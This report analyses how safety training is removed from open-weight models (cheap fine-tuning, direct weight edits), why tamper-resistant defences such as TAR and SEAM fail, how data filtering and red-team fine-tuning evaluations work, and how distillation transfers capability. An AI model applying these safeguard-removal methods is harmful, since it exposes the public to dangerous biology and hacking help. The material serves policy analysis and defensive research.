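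The program's developer told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total, and that he had removed the safety training from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, and downloads are not the same as users, but they suggest that most people who want a model without safety training can download one rather than make it themselves. Google replied that all open models face this problem. Meta declined to comment, though a person close to the company said that it assesses its models before release and holds back any that pose a catastrophic risk it can't sufficiently reduce.

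*Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, reports a test in which Tech Against Terrorism put requests for help with terrorism to 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Two models that had been deliberately stripped of their safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of the requests, but the 27 models together fully refused only 57%. When the testers kept a request's technical content the same and changed its stated purpose from causing harm to research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. Many users could therefore get some of what they wanted from an unaltered model by giving an innocent reason, though a stripped model answers much more reliably and needs no pretext.

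All the costs above come from models far smaller than the largest open ones. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that removal gets harder as models grow, and that stripped versions can perform measurably worse than the originals. Even so, large open models have lost their safeguards within days of release, and targeted removal has been demonstrated on Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. The article reported in July 2026 that nobody outside the company could say how well the safeguards on its successor, the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, would hold up. The figures for Llama 2 and Llama 3, which show almost no loss of ability, may therefore understate how much ability the newest models would lose.

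For a model the size of Kimi K2, the main obstacle is probably memory rather than arithmetic. Kimi K2 has roughly 33 billion active parameters, so it needs about half as much arithmetic per token as Llama 3 70B, but storing all of its trillion parameters takes much more memory than a single GPU has.

For some tasks, an open-weight model may have few effective safeguards to remove. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British-American evaluation, found K3 significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, the same evaluation found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits, which are programs that use software flaws. The testers used the version that K3's developer, Moonshot, served to customers, with its safety training intact.

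Tse and colleagues accept that fine-tuning and running the largest models takes substantial compute and expertise, and they expect this to confine the risk mostly to well-resourced actors. But they point out that a professional team could remove a model's safety training and republish the model for everyone else. Volkov found that for Llama 3, the change fits in a file of less than 100 megabytes, which anyone with a copy of the model can attach to it. The difficulty of removal therefore protects a model only until someone succeeds and shares the result. After that, other users need only the hardware to run the model.

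### Safeguards designed to survive tampering

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make safeguards last after a model is released. Tse and colleagues describe the goal as making removal take an effort closer to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can at most make removal sufficiently onerous.

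Researchers usually measure a defence by how many hostile fine-tuning steps it takes to bring the harmful behaviour back. A step is one adjustment of the weights after one batch of examples. Casper and colleagues report that ordinary safety training fails within dozens of steps, as does "unlearning", which tries to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Papers that introduce a new defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best ones last only several hundred steps. Defences that survive repeated fine-tuning also tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency considerably.

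The difference between the two sets of results is a reason to distrust the figures developers report for their own defences. An attacker can vary the data, the length of training and much else, while the developer tests only some of the combinations. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* concluded in 2025 that dozens of training examples and a few minutes were enough to undo the methods then available. Tse and colleagues cite a case in which fine-tuning on ten examples unrelated to the forgotten subject broke a leading unlearning method. If such examples can bring the knowledge back, the method probably hid it instead of erasing it.

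A large number of steps can also sound more expensive than it is. Suppose a defended model with 8 billion parameters survives 10,000 steps, and each step processes 30,000 tokens, making 300 million tokens in all. Breaking the defence would take

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP

An H100 running at 30% of its peak speed would finish in about 13 hours, which costs around $24 at $1.80 an hour. Casper and colleagues similarly estimate that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They think the attacker might have more trouble obtaining suitable training data, but nobody has established how much of a barrier that is.

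*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) showed that an attacker may not need to fine-tune a model at all. The paper concentrates on two leading defences, TAR and SEAM, which both assume that the attacker will fine-tune. TAR repeatedly simulates hostile fine-tuning while the developer is training the model, and adjusts the weights so that the model still refuses afterwards. SEAM tries to link harmful and useful learning, so that training the model to do harm also damages its general abilities.

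Kuo and colleagues instead tried two attacks that required no training. One edited the weights directly, and the other changed only the model's input text. They report that the attacks raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, the defence and the test. Editing the weights worked much better than changing the input on the largest model they used, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The table gives the range of success rates across three sets of harmful requests, along with the model's score on the MMLU exam.

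| Defence added to the model | Harmful requests that succeeded before the edit | After the edit | MMLU score before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5–13% | 85–97% | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| SEAM | 0–2% | 73–96% | 63.0 | 61.5 |
| TAR | 4–29% | 26–62% | 47.4 | 48.4 |

SEAM gave little protection against the edit. TAR protected better, but the TAR model scored about 20 points lower on the exam, a loss few developers would accept in a product. Removing the safeguards changed scores by no more than 1.5 points, so in this experiment the defences harmed general ability more than the attack did. On a second test, which compared the models' answers to ordinary instructions with reference answers, the edit raised the scores of the undefended and SEAM models but clearly lowered the TAR model's score.

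TAR may also be weaker than the table suggests. The edit's success rate in the table is 26% on one set of requests, but in another experiment in the same paper, with a different set-up, it succeeded 83% of the time on that set. However, the scoring favours the attacker, because the researchers tried 96 variants of the edit and counted the attack on a request as successful if any variant worked. With only ten well-chosen variants, the attack kept 85% of its success on average. The models were also small, and nobody knows whether the defences would work better or worse in a model a hundred times larger.

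Kuo and colleagues propose a defence that trains the model against direct edits. When they added it to TAR, the success rate of the edit fell from 83% to 67%, and the success rate of hostile fine-tuning fell from about 50% to 43%. This is an improvement, but an attacker who can choose between the two methods would still succeed with most requests. Each of these defences blocks particular ways of reaching the knowledge but leaves the knowledge in the weights. Casper and colleagues see the same weakness in earlier work, which trained models to resist only a narrow class of attacks, and they suggest using a more diverse set.

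Developers have also published little about how well their own open-weight models resist tampering. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before its release.

### Why a compute limit cannot reach this step

*The Open-Weight Paradox* lists two compute controls among possible responses to safeguard removal: verifiable logs of training runs, and caps on computing jobs without them. To stop what Volkov did in 2024, a cap would have to be below 7 × 10^17 FLOP, about 40 minutes of work for one H100. This would cover a vast number of ordinary jobs run by students, companies and hobbyists, and an attacker could still avoid it by using a single chip outside the scheme. No limit on training compute would prevent someone from editing the weights directly, because that involves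 no training.

Defences would have to improve enormously to make chip controls relevant again. A model with 400 billion active parameters needs fifty times as much compute per token as one with 8 billion. Even if it could also withstand 10,000 training steps of 30,000 tokens each, removing its safeguards would take about 7 × 10^20 FLOP, less than one hundred-thousandth of the 10^26 FLOP used in a frontier run. For chip controls to matter, removing the safeguards would have to take nearly as much compute as training the model, and *Guardrails Under Test* finds that no open-weight laboratory has publicly and convincingly shown that it can build refusal so deeply into a model.

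So no plausible compute threshold can stop someone from removing the safeguards of a model they already have. After publication, the danger depends on which capabilities the weights contain, and at least one developer has begun to limit those. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights of its newest model in October.

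## Whether fine-tuning adds dangerous ability or only uncovers it

Moonshot's decision to cut hacking data protects people only if later users can't easily add the missing ability. People often conflate the claim that fine-tuning exposes what a model learned in pretraining with the claim that it can add abilities the model didn't learn there. Heim and Koessler's plan to test only the original model relies on the first claim. If the second is also true, the worst case depends on who gets the weights and how much data, skill and money they have.

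### What a model knows once it stops refusing

FAR.AI, a research organisation that works on AI safety, measured how much removing refusals exposes. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between a model as released and the same model without its safeguards. A direct test would need a list of dangerous questions with expert answers, which would be risky to publish. They therefore multiplied two separate scores:

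effective dangerous capability = accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions × rate of compliance with dangerous requests

The accuracy score comes from the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test whose questions are harmless but close to knowledge that a weapon-maker would need. The researchers counted the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer, so a tendency to refuse could not lower the score. To measure compliance, they gave each model 283 open-ended requests about biological weapons and had another model judge the replies.

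Most of the original Llama 3 models complied with fewer than 5% of the requests. Fine-tuning on only 51 examples, or editing the weights directly, raised compliance to as much as 95% and hardly changed accuracy. Accuracy ranged from about 55% for the 1-billion-parameter model to about 85% for the 405-billion-parameter model. At 95% compliance, these two would score 0.52 and 0.81 (compliance multiplied by accuracy), whereas most of the originals scored below 0.05. The gap between original and modified models therefore widens with size, because larger models have more knowledge to expose. The Qwen 2.5 family, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

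This is good evidence for the first claim, because 51 examples can't teach a model much biology, but it is a poor measure of danger. A model that knew nothing but answered everything would score 0.25 by guessing among four options. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be worse at answering dangerous questions than the harmless ones used in their place. Multiple-choice tests also miss some damage: fine-tuning lowered the models' scores on ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, although the direct edit did not.

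### Models that never learned the material

If the knowledge comes from pretraining, fine-tuning should uncover little in a model pretrained without the relevant texts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by pretraining several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, a program searched every document for terms from a list of hazardous-biology vocabulary. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, 8–9% of the total. A milder version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that the search had flagged in the last stage of pretraining. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

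The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the WMDP biology test that hid the answer options, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biology papers. Filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best defences that developers add after pretraining.

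The computing for such an attack would still cost only about $21, as in the earlier 10,000-step example. O'Brien and colleagues think obtaining suitable text is more likely to be the obstacle, because WMDP's data and tests cost over $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material may be harder to assemble. If they are right, filtering makes an attack more expensive, but the attacker spends the extra money on experts and data rather than chips.

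Putting the missing information in the prompt also gets around the filter, without any training. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up, prevented this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. A model with a search engine might therefore make up for much of what it never learned. However, the researchers designed the questions to be trivial for anyone who had the abstract. Planning an experiment from a stack of papers is much harder, and Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether a model with search tools but without the relevant knowledge can match one that has it on complex tasks.

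Filtering may work better in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared filtering out individual tokens with filtering out whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. After document filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the compute. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging, but the study didn't test models near the size of Kimi K3, which has over 1,500 times as many parameters as the largest one it trained.

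Hacking is a harder case for data filtering than biology, because a model that writes good software has to know a lot about how software fails. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering is most durable when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. They leave open whether it can limit skills closely tied to useful ones, such as attacking and defending computer systems.

### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

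The experiments so far concern knowledge that a model either has or lacks. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tested the second claim by trying to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for compute, but who could not have trained such a model from scratch (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

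The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance, which brought refusals close to zero without harming general ability. They then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser, and another on 264 challenges from hacking competitions with a browser and a command line. They compared these versions with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

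In biology, the scores rose a good deal. On long-form questions about creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the expert baseline of 20%. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had built training data for that skill. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four internal biology tests and scored lower on the other three. On average across four external tests, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and using the browser, so training itself added relatively little biological skill.

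Training improved the cyber results less. The score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and all the models, including o3, scored zero on simulated networks unless they received hints. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so refusals were not hiding any ability that training could uncover. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach, and training on a few hundred hacking exercises did not fix these problems. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

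According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High level. This experiment is the most relevant evidence here. It was a severe test in that OpenAI used its best reinforcement-learning methods, which few attackers could match. But gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, which left less room for improvement than a freshly pretrained model would have. The test was also lenient because the training sets were small, the software tools were basic, and nobody tried restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

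That filtering seems to have achieved little. OpenAI had cut several biology data sets roughly in half for gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that cut. A model can learn most of a subject from half of the texts about it, so this result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where the strict filter aimed to remove nearly everything on the subject.

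OpenAI also had an interest in the answer, since it wanted to release the model. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. Its suggestions had to be feasible within 14 business days, and OpenAI adopted 9 of the 17. OpenAI told METR it had set internal thresholds for High biological capability in advance but did not reveal them, so outsiders can't check how close the model came. The review also left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology company that substantially retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. This is perhaps the most plausible way for a model to gain abilities beyond its pretraining and then reach people who could not have retrained it themselves.

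### Counting improvements in compute

Older models often gained more from later changes than gpt-oss did. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed such post-training enhancements, which include fine-tuning, new tools, better prompts and methods of choosing among several answers. To compare them, they used the *compute-equivalent gain*:

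compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the training compute a model without the enhancement would need to match its performance. For example, a 6-billion-parameter model that used a second model to pick the best of 100 answers beat a 175-billion-parameter model on a mathematics test. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26. The table gives four of their estimates.

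| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining compute | Cost of running the model, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | Over 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
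| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 in mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | Over 67 in mathematics, about 5 in science and engineering | About 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the gains were above 5 and some were above 20, the same range that Heim and Koessler cite. Davidson and colleagues concluded that developers should leave a safety margin for undiscovered improvements.

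The individual estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues took them from papers by other researchers, who had reason to pick tests on which their methods did well. A huge gain can also mean that extra pretraining hardly helps on a particular test. Davidson and colleagues thought one estimate for mathematics, a gain of 1.2 million, was implausible. They also expect diminishing returns from combining several enhancements.

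The measure also can't separate the two claims. OpenAI's first instruction-following models had a gain of over 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language tests, which looks much more like uncovering an ability than adding one. But a model that learns to use a search engine can find facts that were never in its weights. Both count as gains, and the difference may not matter to an attacker. It matters to an evaluator, who can find a hidden ability before release but can't test for tools and data that don't exist yet.

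### What reinforcement learning can build

To test whether fine-tuning adds an ability or uncovers one, researchers give a model many attempts at the same problem. A model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in 500. If reinforcement learning raises the rate to 60%, the model becomes far more useful, but it could already solve the problem. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reviews experiments in which pretrained models matched their reinforcement-trained versions once both had enough attempts. Other experiments it reviews found that training did add ability, because models learned to combine two skills that they had previously only used separately.

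According to Qu, the result depends on what the model can do before reinforcement learning. If it sometimes produces a full solution, reinforcement learning makes that solution more frequent. If it has all the component skills but almost never combines them correctly, there may be nothing to reward. At a success rate of one in a million, for example, 10,000 attempts have only a 1% chance of including a success. In tests on three small language models, reinforcement learning failed in this situation but worked well after the models had seen a modest number of worked examples that combined the skills. A model that lacks the component skills has to learn them from new data first.

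*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in chess. The researchers pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used reinforcement learning to train them on chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, this mostly reinforced correct moves that were already likely. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had almost never produced, but it also reinforced wrong ones. Models with more pretraining improved faster during reinforcement learning and were stronger after the same amount of it. A billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. If this holds for large models, each release of better weights lets an attacker get a more capable model on the same budget.

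Training of this kind costs much more than removing refusals, but published prices are scarce. The seven-figure sum in OpenAI's study is a budget that the researchers assumed, not a bill they paid. At $1.80 an hour, $1 million rents an H100 for about 560,000 hours. If reinforcement learning used the chips as efficiently as pretraining, that would provide

(5.6 × 10^5 hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (3 × 10^14 FLOP per second) ≈ 6 × 10^23 FLOP

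For $1 million, a developer could buy 0.6% of the 10^26 FLOP yardstick, and $10 million would buy about 6%. Even the smaller sum is about 400,000 times the $2.50 that Volkov needed to strip the refusals from Llama 3 70B. So only companies, states and well-funded groups could take the route in the second claim, unless one of them publishes the result.

### Untested giants

Like Kimi K3, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 has few effective safeguards to remove. SaferAI, a non-profit, found that the model refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. An ordinary test of such a model already shows most of what removing its safeguards would expose, but not what abilities a determined team could add by fine-tuning it.

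The official figures for Kimi K3 are limited evidence even of what the model can do as Moonshot released it. TechInformed reports that the British and American evaluators ran only some of their cyber tests, because of the way they had to host the model, and based their overall estimate on a single benchmark. To learn how much further training could add, somebody would have to repeat OpenAI's experiment on a model of that size, since the model OpenAI used, gpt-oss-120b, has about 4% as many parameters as Kimi K3.

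## How much capability distillation can carry from one model to another

A team that wants to add abilities to a model needs examples of those abilities, and a stronger model can often supply them more cheaply than human experts. Training on such examples takes so little compute that it would fall below any plausible compute threshold. How much this weakens chip governance depends on what the weaker model learns from the stronger one, and the answer has changed considerably since 2023.

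### What the student learns from

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) describes how to compress large image and speech models into small ones that take less compute to run. An ordinary training example contains only the right answer, but a trained model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the probabilities of the wrong answers are informative too. Given a photograph of a BMW, a model may assign "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. A small model trained to match both probabilities learns something about which objects look alike.

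Probabilities this close to zero have almost no effect on training, so Hinton and colleagues made them larger. A network first computes a score z for each possible answer, then converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of answer i = exp(z_i / T) ÷ the sum of exp(z_j / T) over all answers j

T is the temperature, normally 1. If the scores are 10 for "car", 4 for "garbage truck" and 1 for "carrot", the probabilities at T = 1 are 99.7%, 0.25% and 0.01%. At T = 5, they are 68%, 21% and 11%. The student trains at the higher temperature to match all of the teacher's probabilities, then runs at T = 1.

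On a test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one made 146. When the small network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training data. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" for pictures of other digits.

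A company can use this method on its own models, and anyone can use it with an open-weight teacher. Customers of a closed model generally can't, because they receive only the tokens the model generated, not the probabilities behind them. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) found no evidence that anyone copying American models had obtained the full probabilities. Most of what people now call distillation is ordinary fine-tuning on text written by a stronger model.

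A student model learns much more from a teacher model's written reasoning than from its bare answers. If the answer to a mathematics problem is 12, a student that trains on the answer alone has one or two tokens to learn from, and they don't help with the next problem. A reasoning model also writes out its working, often thousands of tokens long, which shows how to divide up the problem, test an idea and recover from a mistake. The student learns to predict every token of it. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, companies usually hide the full working from customers, and people who copy models particularly want it. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* identifies step-by-step reasoning as the main target in Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026.

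A developer can also filter what the teacher writes. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek's model attempted each reasoning problem several times and DeepSeek kept only the correct attempts. A program can compare a mathematical result with the known answer or run code against a set of tests. For some questions that were harder to mark, another model compared the attempt with a reference answer. DeepSeek also discarded attempts whose reasoning mixed languages or was hard to read.

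Because of this filtering, the student trains on the teacher's best work instead of its average. If a teacher solves a hard problem on 30% of its attempts, ten attempts have a 97% chance of including at least one correct solution. But somebody has to recognise the correct one, which is much easier in mathematics and programming than in planning a laboratory experiment.

### From imitating style to imitating reasoning

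Early results suggested that imitation was mostly superficial. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of text, largely ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, academic subjects and coding, the models were no better than before, and some were worse. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, orderly style, and raters without specialist knowledge missed the errors.

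In the same experiments, training a model on about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of one factual test greatly improved the model's score on that test. Starting from a better pretrained model helped far more than adding conversations.

By 2025, developers had better pretrained models to start from and reasoning models to copy. DeepSeek fine-tuned six open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families on about 800,000 examples from its work on R1, without using reinforcement learning on them. The table compares four of the resulting models with R1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before it answers. AIME is an American school mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond consists of PhD-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

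| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

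The smallest student model scored three times as high as GPT-4o in the mathematics competition, but much lower than GPT-4o on the science and programming tests. The larger students did well on all three.

DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without a teacher, using only reinforcement learning. Training ran for more than 10,000 steps of 512 attempts at problems each, or over five million attempts in total. The model reached 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the student of the same size. For models this small, copying a strong teacher worked better than extensive trial and error.

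Even 800,000 examples may be far more than a student needs. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,000 questions and had one of Google's Gemini models write the reasoning and answers. They discarded badly formatted examples and questions that ordinary Qwen models could already solve, then chose 1,000 varied ones that mostly needed long reasoning. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost about $12 at $1.80 per chip-hour. Its AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when the researchers made it continue reasoning past the point where it would have stopped, compared with 60.0% for the teacher.

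AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain from fine-tuning amounts to seven more correct answers. The gain in science was smaller, from 49.0% to 56.6%. Only 53.6% of the teacher's 1,000 answers were correct, and the student could already solve 84% of the problems on MATH-500, another competition test, before the fine-tuning. It therefore probably learned less about mathematics than about working at length and checking its work. Much of the gain seems to come from ability it already had. A larger set of examples seems to do more, however, since DeepSeek's student of the same size scored 16 points higher on AIME after training on 800 times as many.

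Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tries to express such gains as compute savings. Distilling R1 was worth several times the student's pretraining compute when measured by GPQA but several orders of magnitude when measured by mathematics, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the choice of test. Epoch AI therefore looked for broader evidence. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is plausibly several times smaller than GPT-5, yet human voters preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time. From this thin evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, though probably not tenfold, and by more for a narrow skill.

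Buying answers from the best available model to train a student model doesn't guarantee that the student will improve. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, reports in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that two leading projects with fully open recipes had great difficulty using the strongest models as teachers. A smaller, less obvious model often worked better as a teacher. In other cases, a teacher's outputs have unexpectedly made the student worse.

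### A student for a few thousand dollars

Suppose a developer trains a student with 32 billion parameters on 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each, and goes through the set twice. The student processes 8 billion tokens, which takes

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (8 × 10^9) ≈ 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP

These assumptions are close to what DeepSeek did: its examples averaged 5,355 tokens, and it made two to three passes. R1 itself began as DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining it took

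6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is more than 2,000 times as much. At 30% of its peak speed, one H100 would train the student in about 1,400 hours, for roughly $2,600. Producing the examples cost more. DeepSeek reports that it took 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000, and that all the training and data that turned V3 into R1 cost $294,000.

The small figure leaves out the student's own pretraining, which Alibaba had already done. If Alibaba used 15 trillion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek used for V3, pretraining a 32-billion-parameter model took about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly as much as V3. Distillation took little compute here because the teacher and the student were both large models that already existed.

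### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, the three leading American developers said that competitors were distilling their models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detail. It accuses three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it wanted, according to Anthropic |
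|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other models' answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use and coordination of tools |

When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Google described a single campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that sought its model's reasoning but did not explicitly name a culprit, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) from CNAS, an American think tank that favours stronger countermeasures. These accounts come from companies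 with a commercial interest in the subject and cover only what the companies detected.

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much text the companies obtained. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, for a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens, most of them obtained by MiniMax. That is 35 to 90 times as much text as DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1. Lambert thinks this much text could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect.

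Anthropic argues that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, so it strengthens the case for export controls. The arithmetic supports this only in part. Training a model with 33 billion active parameters once on 400 billion tokens takes

6 × (3.3 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^11) ≈ 8 × 10^22 FLOP

A thousand H100s could do this in about three days. Generating the text could take far more compute. A teacher with 400 billion active parameters would need 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^11), or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, all on the seller's chips. A company short of chips can therefore use its competitors' compute through distillation. Export controls would still limit the steps before and after distillation, including pretraining the student and running it for customers.

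The Next Web reported that three US security agencies issued an advisory in September accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters then reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. Its investigation, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes software that automates distillation and specialist workers who prepare the material.

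In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan described training a smaller model on GPT-4o's plans so that it could coordinate teams of programming agents. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to spread AI through industry, but don't instruct companies to distil American models.

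The review is good evidence that the practice is widespread and that Chinese researchers discuss it openly. It is weaker evidence about the best Chinese models, because the published projects used modest amounts of data and teacher models that were no longer the strongest available.

### The main reason or one factor among several

An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two unnamed people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, calling it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

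CNAS argues that distillation must be valuable, because capable companies in a fiercely competitive market would not otherwise invest so much in it. It also cites Chinese researchers who describe their industry as dependent on shortcuts, and notes that China has relatively few companies that sell expert-written training data. But a method can save a company money without being essential. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a practitioner at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils models, contends that China has plenty of experts who could write the same material, and that companies distil models because doing so is much cheaper and easier. It argues that losing access would raise their costs but not massively slow their progress.

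The essay also argues that the big improvements come later, from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. There the model must learn from its own attempts, and a teacher's examples only help it get started. DeepSeek showed that a model can start without them by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained V3, which raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. This is strong evidence that a company can build reasoning ability without distilling it from another model, but DeepSeek acknowledges that V3's pretraining data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models.

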